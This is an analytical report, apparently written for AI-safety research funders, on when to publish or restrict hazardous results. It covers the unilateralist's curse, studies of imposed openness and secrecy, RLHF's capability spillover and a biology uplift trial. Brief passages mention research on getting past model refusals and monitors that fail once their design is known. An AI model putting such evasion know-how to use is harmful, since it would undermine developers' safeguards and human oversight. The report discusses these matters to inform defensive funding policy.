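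On this view, a funder should judge a spillover by how much it speeds up a dangerous ability compared with the protection against it. Suppose, for illustration, that the ability will arrive in 36 months and the protection in 40, leaving four months of exposure. If a published result brings the ability forward by two months and the protection by six, both arrive in month 34 and the gap closes. If it instead brings the ability forward by eight months, the ability arrives in month 28 and the exposure grows to six months. A spillover is therefore not by itself a reason to withhold a result, which does net damage only if it speeds up the ability more than the protection.

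Sandbrink and colleagues say that this test works only when people can anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They later weakened their claim, from calling the idea a "principle" for responsible innovation in the first version of *Differential technology development* to calling it a "consideration" in the later title. The weaker claim seems right for research funding, because one agency controls the timing of its own projects and little else. It can still use the idea on a small scale, for example by asking a grantee who has found both an attack and a defence to publish the defence first and the details of the attack some months later.

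### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a hazardous result will be more useful to people who want to misuse it or to people who want to prevent misuse. Two factors in their framework are especially helpful for a funder.

The harm from publishing a result depends partly on whether attackers would discover it without help. If they already know it, or soon will, publication gives them little and may help defenders a great deal. A funder should therefore count only the additional harm from publication, which may be far smaller than the total harm the knowledge could do. It should also count only the additional benefit, since defenders might have found the result on their own.

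The other factor is whether an adequate defence exists, since knowledge doesn't help defenders who cannot act on it. In computer security they usually can, because a company that learns of a flaw in its software can write a repair and send it to its customers, often within days. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their ideas about disclosure from debates over software flaws, where publication often favours defence, and cannot assume the same for AI. For example, a scam that imitates a relative's voice on the telephone exploits a person's trust, which nobody can repair with a software update.

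Publishing safety research can help either defenders or attackers. For example, a paper might describe a new way past a model's refusals. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can change its filters to protect every user. If the developer has released the model for download, it cannot update the copies on other people's machines, and the paper mostly helps attackers until people move to a newer model. A rule that sorts projects by subject would treat both cases alike. A better rule would depend on who can fix the problem and how quickly. If someone can, the funder might require the researcher to tell them first and publish after a fixed interval.

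Publishing a defence can also do harm. A program that monitors an AI system for suspicious behaviour may work less well once people know exactly what it looks for. But a monitor that works only while its design is secret may fail anyway when somebody experiments with it, and outside researchers are likely to find that weakness sooner if they can see the code.

The conflict hardly arises for some results. *The Singapore Consensus* calls these "areas of mutual interest" and compares them with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. Its examples include verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and some risk evaluations. Such work gives a company little advantage over its rivals, and an accident or a malicious user harms the whole industry.

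Song and colleagues go too far when they add that no organisation benefits from AI incidents, because a company may well gain customers when a competitor has an accident. Companies with a common interest in sharing may still not share, because each would prefer that the others do the work of cleaning up code and answering questions about it. Public money is well suited to paying for this work. A funder can require publication in these areas with the least risk that firms will refuse.

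### Many grantees who decide separately

If several grantees hold the same hazardous result, the least cautious one decides whether it becomes public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this happens even when all the grantees want only the common good.

In one model, publishing a result has a true value that nobody knows. Each person estimates it with an independent random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so publication would do harm, and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. One person acting alone will wrongly publish about 16% of the time. For *N* people, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. The chance rises because the highest estimate tends to be higher in a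 larger group, even though the individual estimates are no more biased.

One group can publish hazardous information that others have chosen to keep secret. In the late 1970s, for example, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

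The same mathematics applies in reverse when several people can each block a result. If publication has a true value of +1 and four reviewers each have a veto, at least one will wrongly use it about half the time. A funder who responds to the unilateralist's curse by requiring more approvals may therefore suppress a lot of useful research.

The model gives a rough comparison of funders' terms. Suppose a grantee and an official judge a result independently, with errors of the size above. The 2024 British terms made publication the default and required both to agree before a result was withheld, so a result worth −1 would be published about 29% of the time and a result worth +1 about 97% of the time. If both had to agree to publish, the harmful result would be published 3% of the time and the good one 71%. A panel of five that votes by majority does better than either rule, because it publishes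 about 3% of the harmful results and 97% of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues likewise find that majority voting comes close to the best possible outcome in their simulations.

However, a panel must see the result to vote on it, and when the information itself is dangerous, each extra reader adds slightly to the risk. People who cannot consult each other can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what they would think if everyone else had decided against publishing, since their own choice matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with two people, each should publish only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1.

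These figures hold only if people err independently, but grantees in one programme read the same papers and may take advice from the same officials. If all ten made the same mistake, they would behave like one person and the risk would fall from 82% back to 16%. The assumption that everyone cares only for the common good makes the risk look too low, because researchers earn jobs and promotion by publishing. Only one person may hold a given result, in which case there is no curse, though that person can still decide badly.

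Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often contain the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite a warning about side effects, because later trials can catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI combines all three. Publication also has no safeguard like these later trials, because nobody can recall a file once people have copied it.

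*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, is more hostile to a general duty to conform, which it presents as another drag on progress. It asks people who favour restraint to point to specific harms. The essay relies partly on Bostrom and colleagues' concession that many advances came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. The objection is persuasive against a rule for all research, but much weaker against a panel that reviews only the few results for which somebody has described a specific and serious harm.

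### A worked example with invented numbers

None of the following numbers comes from data. They show only how the considerations combine.

In a simple example, a research result is worth 2 to each of ten laboratories, and releasing it would do additional harm *H* in the same units. Under an open grant, all ten laboratories benefit and all of the harm occurs, so the public gains 20 − *H*. Under controlled access, approved laboratories receive 70% of the benefit, 20% of the harm still occurs, and the scheme costs 1 to run, so the gain is 14 − 0.2*H* − 1 = 13 − 0.2*H*. Under a tax credit with no disclosure, only the firm that did the work benefits, so the gain is 2 regardless of *H*.

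| Harm from release (*H*) | Open grant | Controlled access | Credit, no disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| 8.75 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 55 | −35 | 2 | 2 |
| 80 | −60 | −3 | 2 |

Open release is best below *H* = 8.75, a little under half of the total benefit. Controlled access is best from there up to 55, and above 55 the firm should keep the result secret. If half the harm leaked out rather than a fifth, the lower boundary would rise to 14 and the upper one would fall to 22. Leakier controls therefore favor both open release and secrecy, and controlled access is best over a wide range only if it prevents most of the harm.

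The funder does not know *H* in advance. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being 1 and a 5% chance of being 200, for an average of 10.95. A funder who had to choose before the work began would prefer controlled access, with an expected gain of 10.8, to open release, with 9.05. But if reviewers could look at the finished result and tell the two cases apart, they would publish the harmless one for a gain of 19 and leave the dangerous one with its discoverer for a gain of 2, so the expected gain would be 18.15. In this example, waiting to decide adds more than 7, far more than a review would plausibly cost. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the true advantage would be smaller, but a grant agreement that fixes either openness or secrecy at the start would lose all of it.

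### Firms that refuse the condition

The example so far assumes that every firm accepts the funder's terms, but a firm may refuse an openness condition for several reasons. Publication may give rivals a method that the firm partly paid for, or reveal how its unreleased model works. The firm may have to describe flaws in a product it sells, which can alarm customers and help people who want to sue. Terms that officials apply case by case add uncertainty. DARPA's exemption for intellectual property that existed before the contest suggests that the contest's organisers understood the problem.

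Suppose firms that refuse a grant do no research, and every firm would take a tax credit. At *H* = 5, an open grant is worth 15 per project and a credit is worth 2, so the grant does better if more than 2/15 of firms (about 13%) accept it. The controlled-access grant, worth 12, needs about 17% acceptance. At *H* = 15, the open grant is worth 5 and needs 40% acceptance, while controlled access needs 20%. A funder who expects many refusals should therefore consider controlled access before giving up on conditions.

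The 13% figure is low because publication multiplies the benefit by ten, and it rests on some favourable assumptions. The firms that refuse may be the ones with the most valuable results. If the firms that accept produce results worth only 1 to each laboratory, the open grant is worth 5 at *H* = 5 and the required share rises to 40%. A refusal by one of the few companies that build the most advanced models could also prevent work that nobody else has the equipment to do, including university researchers, who want to publish anyway.

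Other simplifications in the example make the credit look better than it is. A firm that values a result at 2 and must spend 3 to get it will not do the research for a credit of at most 14%, or 0.42, but it would accept a grant that covers the whole cost, even though it would lose some of its advantage through publication. If a firm would have done the research anyway, the credit only lowers its tax bill. In that case, an open grant is worth having even if only one firm in a hundred accepts it. The example also leaves out what each scheme costs the taxpayer.

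Most of the inputs are unknown. Gan's remark about the productivity of safety research applies to the benefit of 2 per laboratory. For safety research, nobody appears to have measured the additional harm from release, or the shares of benefit and harm that remain under controlled access. Researchers have tested some parts of the question, such as how much AI systems help with particular kinds of misuse, but those test scores don't measure the amount of harm. Benefit and harm may also lack a common unit. Gan declines to combine his two outcomes, the value of AI services and the risk of catastrophe, into one figure, but a funder who compares 20 with *H* does so implicitly.

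The share of firms that would accept an openness condition is probably the easiest input to estimate. An agency could offer the same grant with and without the condition and compare the number of applications. Natural experiments in other fields already give some idea of how researchers respond to imposed openness.

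## Studies of what happens when openness or secrecy is imposed

Economists have studied several occasions when a government or company suddenly opened or closed access to research results. Their studies provide estimates of some of the quantities invented for the worked example, but not of harm.

Researchers look for cases where openness or secrecy was imposed because simply comparing open work with closed work can mislead. Price (2015), in *New research article examining the impact of the National Institutes of Health*, reproduces the abstract of one comparison, which found that other researchers cited NIH-funded articles from 2009 26% more often over five years if the articles were in PubMed Central, the free archive, even after allowing for the journal. NIH's 2008 access policy was a likely cause, but the archive was also growing, and Google Scholar had begun to index it. Researchers may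 also take more trouble to deposit their best papers.

A natural experiment reduces this problem, because something outside the researchers' control decides which results become open. Economists then usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose citations to newly opened work rise from 10 a year to 15, while citations to comparable work rise from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is 5 minus 2, or 3 citations a year. The estimate is wrong if the two groups would have changed by different amounts anyway.

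### Access to research materials

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. It restricted academic use and claimed rights over discoveries that scientists made with the mice. In the late 1990s NIH signed two agreements with DuPont that gave academics a free licence, removed DuPont's claims on later discoveries and made the mice available through the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier.

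*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compares citations to more than 2,000 journal articles, each describing a new type of laboratory mouse. About 10% of the articles described mice covered by the agreements. The rest described mice that scientists had made with other techniques or that had mutated spontaneously. After the agreements, citations to the first group rose significantly relative to the second. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) reports that an early version of the study found an increase of 20 to 40%.

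Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before. The citing articles appeared in a wider range of journals and used keywords that no one had previously linked to that mouse. A grant officer who asks the likely users of a result whether they need it open will therefore miss the users nobody thought of.

The kind of research that grew depended on which barrier the agreement removed. Scientists had struggled to obtain Cre-lox mice at all, and after the agreement citations to them rose in basic research journals. Scientists could already get Onco mice but needed separate licences as they moved towards applications, and citations to these mice rose in applied journals.

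Required openness could still discourage people from making new mice, since later researchers would capture more of the value. In the version published in 2016, Murray and colleagues found that the creation of new engineered mice did not fall. This is reassuring about academics, who benefit from citations, but less so about firms that hope to sell what they make. The study's main weakness is that the agreements changed price, legal risk and physical supply at once. A funder who requires only an open-source licence changes one of the three, and might get a smaller effect.

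Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied supply more directly. They looked at biological resource centres, government-funded collections that keep cells and other biological materials, verify their identity, and send them to scientists who ask. Comparing materials in the centres with materials elsewhere would have the usual problem that scientists may deposit the most useful ones. Furman and Stern instead used materials that reached a centre long after the original article, often for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as the retirement of a collection's keeper. They could then compare the change in citations to an article after the deposit with the change for similar articles over the same period.

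They found that better materials did tend to end up in the centres, but that deposit also raised citations, and the gain grew with time. The estimate of this gain assumes that the late deposits were unrelated to scientific promise, which is easier to believe when a whole collection changes hands than when somebody chose to send a single item. Citations also measure only whether researchers used the work, not what came of it.

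These two studies are probably the best guide to safety tools and test sets. A program on a former student's web page is legally open, but it may no longer run after two years. DARPA's archive of the AIxCC systems is closer to a resource centre.

### Free access to papers

The best evidence on papers comes from the same 2008 NIH policy, which allowed a delay of up to a year before articles became free. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (Bryan and Ozcan, 2021) estimates that the policy raised the share of funded articles that anyone could read for free by 50 percentage points. After the policy, patents cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often. Patent citations did not change for research without NIH funding or for NIH-funded research in journals that the policy did not affect, and neither did citations by academics.

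If the whole gain came from the half of the articles that became free, patents cited those articles about 24% to 54% more often. The gain came only from inventors. University scientists mostly had library subscriptions already, so the policy changed little for them, whereas a small company might have had to pay for each article.

Bryan and Ozcan counted references in the text of each patent rather than those on its front page, which serve largely to establish whether the invention is new. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat found in *In-Text Patent Citations* that only 24% of the academic articles cited on front pages also appear in the text, and that only 31% of those cited in the text appear on the front page. They think the text is the better record of what inventors used. But an inventor may already have had the idea and cited a free article because it was easy to find. Bryan and Ozcan's study therefore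 shows that industry used the research more, but not that it invented more.

A later mandate in another field had a larger effect. From 2014 the US Department of Energy required its 17 national laboratories to publish peer-reviewed articles without a paywall. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Scientific Research and Technological Development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 300,000 publications from 2012 to 2018 and found that articles under the mandate were used 42% more in patents. Academic citations again did not rise. The latest articles had been out for only a few years, so the figure mostly describes early use in patents.

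R&D World reports that large publishers have asked authors for fees of almost $5,000 to almost $13,000 to lift the delay on free access that NIH no longer allows. Elizabeth Selvin, a professor at Johns Hopkins, said she could no longer recommend the same journals to her trainees. Such a fee would be a serious expense on a £50,000 grant. Most machine-learning researchers avoid it by posting free manuscripts, so a duty to publish openly would change little in their field.

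### Restricted access to gene data

Williams studied a restriction much milder than secrecy. The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, required its laboratories to post each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began a competing effort in 1999 and released an incomplete draft in 2001. For up to two years, Celera controlled the genes that it had sequenced but the public project had not.

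Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute them, and firms had to negotiate a licence to develop products from them. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, although it was publicly known that the Human Genome Project would release all the same genes by 2003.

Williams identified 1,682 Celera genes, about 6% of the total. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on the link between a Celera gene and a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes that became available in 2001. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. She calculates that there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests if Celera's genes had been studied and used in tests at the same rates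 as the others.

Celera's terms do not explain all of that gap, because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one for Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising genes on average. The number of papers published about each gene before 2001 confirms this. Williams therefore ran two further tests that did not compare Celera's genes with other genes.

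One test followed each gene over time. After Celera's control ended, a gene attracted 0.11 more papers a year, about 45% of the average. The increase came in the first year and lasted, with no sign of a burst of papers that researchers had been holding back. The other test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project re-sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it re-sequenced in 2003. Earlier papers did not predict which group a gene fell into, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. New papers on the two groups soon appeared at similar rates, but knowledge of what the genes did stayed about a year behind in the second group, apparently because of the extra year of control.

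Williams estimates the overall reduction in research and products at 20 to 30% and attributes it to the difficulty of bargaining over licences. Celera did not know what a test would cost a developer to produce, and a developer who explained its idea to get a licence gave the idea away, which is the problem Arrow described. The DuPont agreements avoided such negotiations by giving every academic the same short contract. A controlled-access scheme could do the same, and would probably reduce research and products less than Celera's licensing did.

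The estimate's main omission is Celera's reason for taking part. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and began work on an early draft. If Celera took part because it expected to control the genes, and its involvement sped up everyone's work, the restrictions may have done more good than harm. Williams suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to put the genes in the public domain might have kept the benefit without the restrictions. This is close to a prize with a release condition and, as with other prizes, the sponsor must decide what the result is worth.

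### Secrecy by order

Total secrecy is harder to study because secret results leave few traces. One exception is the secrecy that the American patent office imposed during the Second World War. From July 1940 the office could order applicants to keep an invention secret for as long as it thought necessary, and applicants could not appeal. From 1941 violators could be imprisoned for two years. The office issued roughly 11,200 orders, covering about one in 25 applications, for inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

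*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports that four agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough to impose secrecy. Lifting an order required all four to agree, which took two to six months. This is the veto problem shown in this report's arithmetic on several reviewers. One official at the time admitted that the natural tendency was to play safe and leave the order in place.

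On 30 November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. An invention from 1940 might by then have been secret for five years, but one from the middle of 1945 for only a few months. Gross used that difference instead of simply comparing secret patents with open ones. Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, and the secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as others of the same type and year, so a simple comparison would have made secrecy look good for research.

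Gross instead measured how the gap in citations between secret and open patents of the same technical class and year changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. Among applicants without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, so the review itself was not the cause. The loss of citations was concentrated in inventions from three to four years later and then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy removed a generation of follow-on work but that inventors did not forget the original ideas, a milder result than the permanent delay Williams found.

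The estimate has weaknesses. Gross found no significant effect across all patents together, nor among wartime research contractors, who could ask permission to share an invention with reliable partners. This might mean limited sharing was enough to prevent the loss, but contractors differed from other firms in many ways. The patent office also began printing citations only in 1947, so the earliest follow-on work is missing from the citation data. Gross got similar results by tracing new words from patent titles into the titles of later patents.

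Secrecy also changed what firms chose to work on. Firms that had a large share of their patent applications in a field ordered secret were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. These firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is less likely, because large firms are better placed to rely on trade secrets and they reacted less. Almost none of the new chemical terms from Du Pont's secret patents appeared in its 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, while about 10% of comparable terms did. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

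There is some evidence that the orders worked. Until 1945, new terms from the titles of secret patents appeared in books and in the text of other patents no more often than other new terms did, but their use jumped that year. This shows that the orders kept the ideas out of public view, but not that they kept them from an enemy. Gross left out the atomic bomb project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945, and Soviet spies obtained a great deal of information about the bomb without relying on publications.

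In 1951 Congress corrected some of the faults by limiting secrecy orders to one-year terms, which an agency must ask to renew, and by giving applicants a right of appeal. From 2005 to 2015 the patent office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. A funder that restricts a safety result could easily adopt both rules, which neither British scheme has.

### Whether conditions keep firms away

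A funder also needs to know how many firms would refuse its terms. The most debated case concerns prices, not publication. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a company works with government scientists and can get a licence to the inventions. From 1989, NIH's agreements included a clause calling for a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public investment and the public's needs. An advisory panel examined the clause in 1994, and NIH removed it in April 1995. Harold Varmus, the director, said the clause had driven industry away from useful collaborations without enough public benefit to make up for it.

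The number of agreements then rose from 32 in 1995 to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. Opponents of such conditions still cite these figures, as Conservatives for Property Rights did in a 2021 submission on federal patent rules. Love (2021) replies in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* that most of the rise came from a change in what NIH counted. In 1996 NIH introduced "materials" agreements, which resemble ordinary contracts for transferring research materials, and the 1996 and 1997 totals include them. Love writes for Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for lower drug prices.

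| Fiscal year | Standard agreements | Materials agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 41 | – | 41 |
| 1994 | 31 | – | 31 |
| 1995 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 |
| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 |

Love is right about the count. NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics* also lists the two types of agreement separately, and its figures for 2003 to 2011 match his. The number of standard agreements rose by about a quarter, from 160 in the five years ending in 1995 to 201 in the next five. NIH's budget rose by 44% between the same periods, so the number of standard agreements per billion dollars fell from 3.2 to 2.8.

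His figures don't show that the clause was harmless, though. Standard agreements had grown from 1 in 1985 to 42 in 1989, and growth stopped in the first full year of the clause. But growth did not resume after the clause ended, and the yearly number stayed between 22 and 48 until 2011, which suggests that the programme had reached its natural size. Some firms that would once have signed a standard agreement to get materials may also have used the new type instead, in which case the standard figures understate the recovery.

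There is no comparison group, such as an agency that signed similar agreements without the clause, but the figures still give a rough range. If removing the clause caused the whole rise in standard agreements, 160 were signed with it when 201 might have been signed without it, so about 80% of firms accepted it. If every materials agreement also counts as a firm that the clause had kept away, only 160 of 624 accepted, or 26%, which is surely too low. In the worked example, an open grant needed 13% acceptance to beat a tax credit when the harm from release was 5, and 40% when it was 15. Acceptance of the clause would meet the 13% threshold on either estimate, but the 40% threshold only on the higher one, which uses Love's count.

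A publication condition might deter different firms than a price limit would, because a price limit matters only if a product succeeds, while a publication condition affects a firm as soon as it has a result. NIH could also offer companies scientists and materials they could not get elsewhere, which gave them a reason to accept terms they disliked. A safety funder that offers only money has less to bargain with, especially when the applicant is a large AI company.

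### What carries over to AI safety

The studies are more useful for choosing between open release and controlled access than between open release and secrecy. Except under the wartime orders, the restricted results were never fully closed, since academics could read Celera's data and libraries subscribed to journals. The worked example assumed that controlled access would preserve 70% of the benefit of open release. Williams found a loss of 20 to 30%, which would leave 70 to 80%, so the assumption was reasonable, if a little pessimistic. At 80%, controlled access becomes the better choice once the harm from release exceeds 6.25, instead of 8.75.

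The tenfold difference between an open result and one that a single firm keeps has much less support. None of these studies measured it, and people often get hold of a closed result anyway by subscribing, paying for a licence or rediscovering it. A funder should therefore expect a smaller gain from an openness condition than the example suggests, and should want a higher acceptance rate before relying on such a condition.

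Most of the evidence concerns biology, where patents matter a lot and a discovery can take years to reach a product. AI companies replace their leading models within months. If a year's restriction also delays knowledge by a year in AI, the knowledge may arrive after the systems it describes have gone out of use. AI companies probably also rely less on patents than drug companies do, so the increase in patent citations after the NIH and energy mandates is weak evidence of how much they would use a newly published safety method. Test sets also become less useful once developers have trained on them, whereas a mouse strain is as useful to the thousandth laboratory as to the first.

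The results on firms' behaviour seem more likely to transfer, because they depend more on money than on biology. The firms that left fields where secrecy orders were common were small and had no government customer. A funder that reserves the right to withhold results could expect start-ups to do the same, and could reduce the effect by paying them for results it asks them to keep back. DSIT's power to end a grant without giving a reason increases the effect.

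The largest gap in these studies is that none measures harm. They all count papers, patents or products, and treat more of them as better. A citation count does not show whether a researcher used a published attack to build a defence or a stronger attack. It also does not show whether a safety method makes systems safer or mostly makes them more capable, since both kinds attract follow-on work. Gross counts the missing generation of inventions as a loss caused by secrecy, but if a funder withheld a method because it would speed up dangerous systems, the funder would have intended to prevent some of that work.

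## Measurements of misuse, capability gains and spoiled tests

People who argue against releasing safety research usually worry that it will advance AI capabilities, enable misuse, or spoil tests by letting them into developers' training data. Researchers have measured something about each harm, but none of their studies compares safety research that a funder released with similar research that a funder held back. A funder therefore has to make a further assumption to apply the results.

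### How a safety method became a product ingredient

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why capability spillover is hard to measure. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict the answers, and the robot practised whatever earned a high predicted rating. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

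OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in early 2022 it published figures suggesting how much it helped. People generally preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights that had been trained on human ratings to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training. Training the largest model on ratings took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way.

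These figures measure usefulness, which is slightly different from capability. The models trained on ratings did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation, until OpenAI changed the training to reduce the drop in scores. The method mostly made existing ability easier to use. But customers pay for usefulness, and that revenue funds larger models, so the method may have led to later systems being built sooner without adding much ability itself.

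Nobody knows how large the effect was, since that depends on what would have happened without the method. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, argued in 2023 that the effect was small, because simpler techniques worked nearly as well at the time and companies would have adopted the method anyway as it became more valuable. But ChatGPT drew money and competitors into the field that might otherwise have come later.

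Publication also explains only part of the effect. OpenAI and DeepMind invented the method and would have had it without publishing it, so publication mainly helped their rivals catch up. If a public funder had paid for the work, an openness condition would have influenced only the part due to publication.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a more systematic way to separate safety from capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in general ability as an advance in safety. They suspected that many safety tests made this easy because a model could score higher just by being larger.

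One study compared the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After rescaling the scores so that every test counted equally, it used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most. That sum, called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a single number described each model fairly well. Llama-3 70B, one of the strongest open models of the time, scored 4.58, while a Qwen model with half a billion weights scored −7.56.

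Ren and colleagues then checked whether the models that ranked high on general ability also ranked high on each safety test, with every safety test scored so that higher meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when two rankings agree exactly, zero when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%, and the general-ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

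| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| How much people like the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| How much people like the answers | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising stronger systems | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Accuracy and honest confidence together | Brier score | 95.5% |
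| Honest confidence alone | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Lack of social bias | Three tests | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resistance to attempts to get past refusals | Three tests | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −87.5% to −81.1% |

For the two confidence measures, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on a broad knowledge test instead of the capabilities score. These measures show most clearly how a test can mislead. The Brier score improves when a model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely, but also when the model gets more answers right. A developer could therefore report a better score after training a larger model whose confidence matched its accuracy no more closely than before.

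The negative figures matter more to a funder. More capable models flattered their users more and knew more of the hazardous material in Li and colleagues' published questions. If that pattern holds, a safety method that also improves general ability will tend to increase hazardous knowledge too, unless someone removes it.

However, the study does not measure spillover directly, because it compares tests across different models rather than measuring what happens when somebody applies a method. A new training method might improve one model's score on TruthfulQA without changing anything else, even though TruthfulQA tracks general ability across models. A more direct design is to apply the method to a single model and measure its general ability before and after, as Li and colleagues did when they removed hazardous knowledge from a model. Even this design would miss the commercial effect of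 a method that makes a model easier to sell.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons. In early work on image recognition, researchers proposed safety measures that accounted for general ability, but later researchers drifted back to ones that didn't. Ren and colleagues prefer tests whose scores already account for general ability, as the measure of confidence alone does.

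The sample was small, and several of the models came from the same families. With 26 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true value between about −10% and 60%. The high correlations are therefore more reliable than the low ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may give different figures. Several of the researchers had written tests they were judging. They did not obviously favour their own work, since WMDP came out well but ETHICS, whose development one of them had led, came out badly.

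Defenders of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend, reply that a property can matter even if it usually rises with ability, because a system may behave well in familiar situations and pursue the wrong goal in new ones. Ren and colleagues fairly answer that current tests do not detect this failure. But their conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research goes well beyond their data, because correlations between test scores can discredit a test but provide little evidence about a theory that nobody has tested well.

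Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of the problem, because researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when a funder wants safety research. A government that spends more on safety research strengthens that incentive. It could weaken the incentive at little expense by requiring grantees to report a model's general-ability scores before and after applying their method. The scores would also give the funder some evidence of spillover into capabilities before it decided whether to insist on publication.

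### Help for novices in a laboratory

The harm from publishing a dangerous result depends on how many people try to use it, how much it raises their chance of success, and how much damage each success does. Researchers can estimate the change in the chance of success by experiment. The largest public experiment of this kind in biology tested AI assistants rather than publications.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks of summer 2025 in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Their tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that delivers gene therapy. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77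 participants to use the web and leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the web without AI. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five in the web group (6.6%). In one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web group, though chance could plausibly explain that gap. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

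Fewer people finished than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the web group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models of mid-2025 might therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely.

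The result is only indirect evidence about the effect of publishing research, because both groups could read every open paper on the web. A direct test would give both groups the same AI system and let one group read a paper that the other could not find. Using a dangerous paper would itself spread the danger, but researchers could use a harmless technique that they had not yet published.

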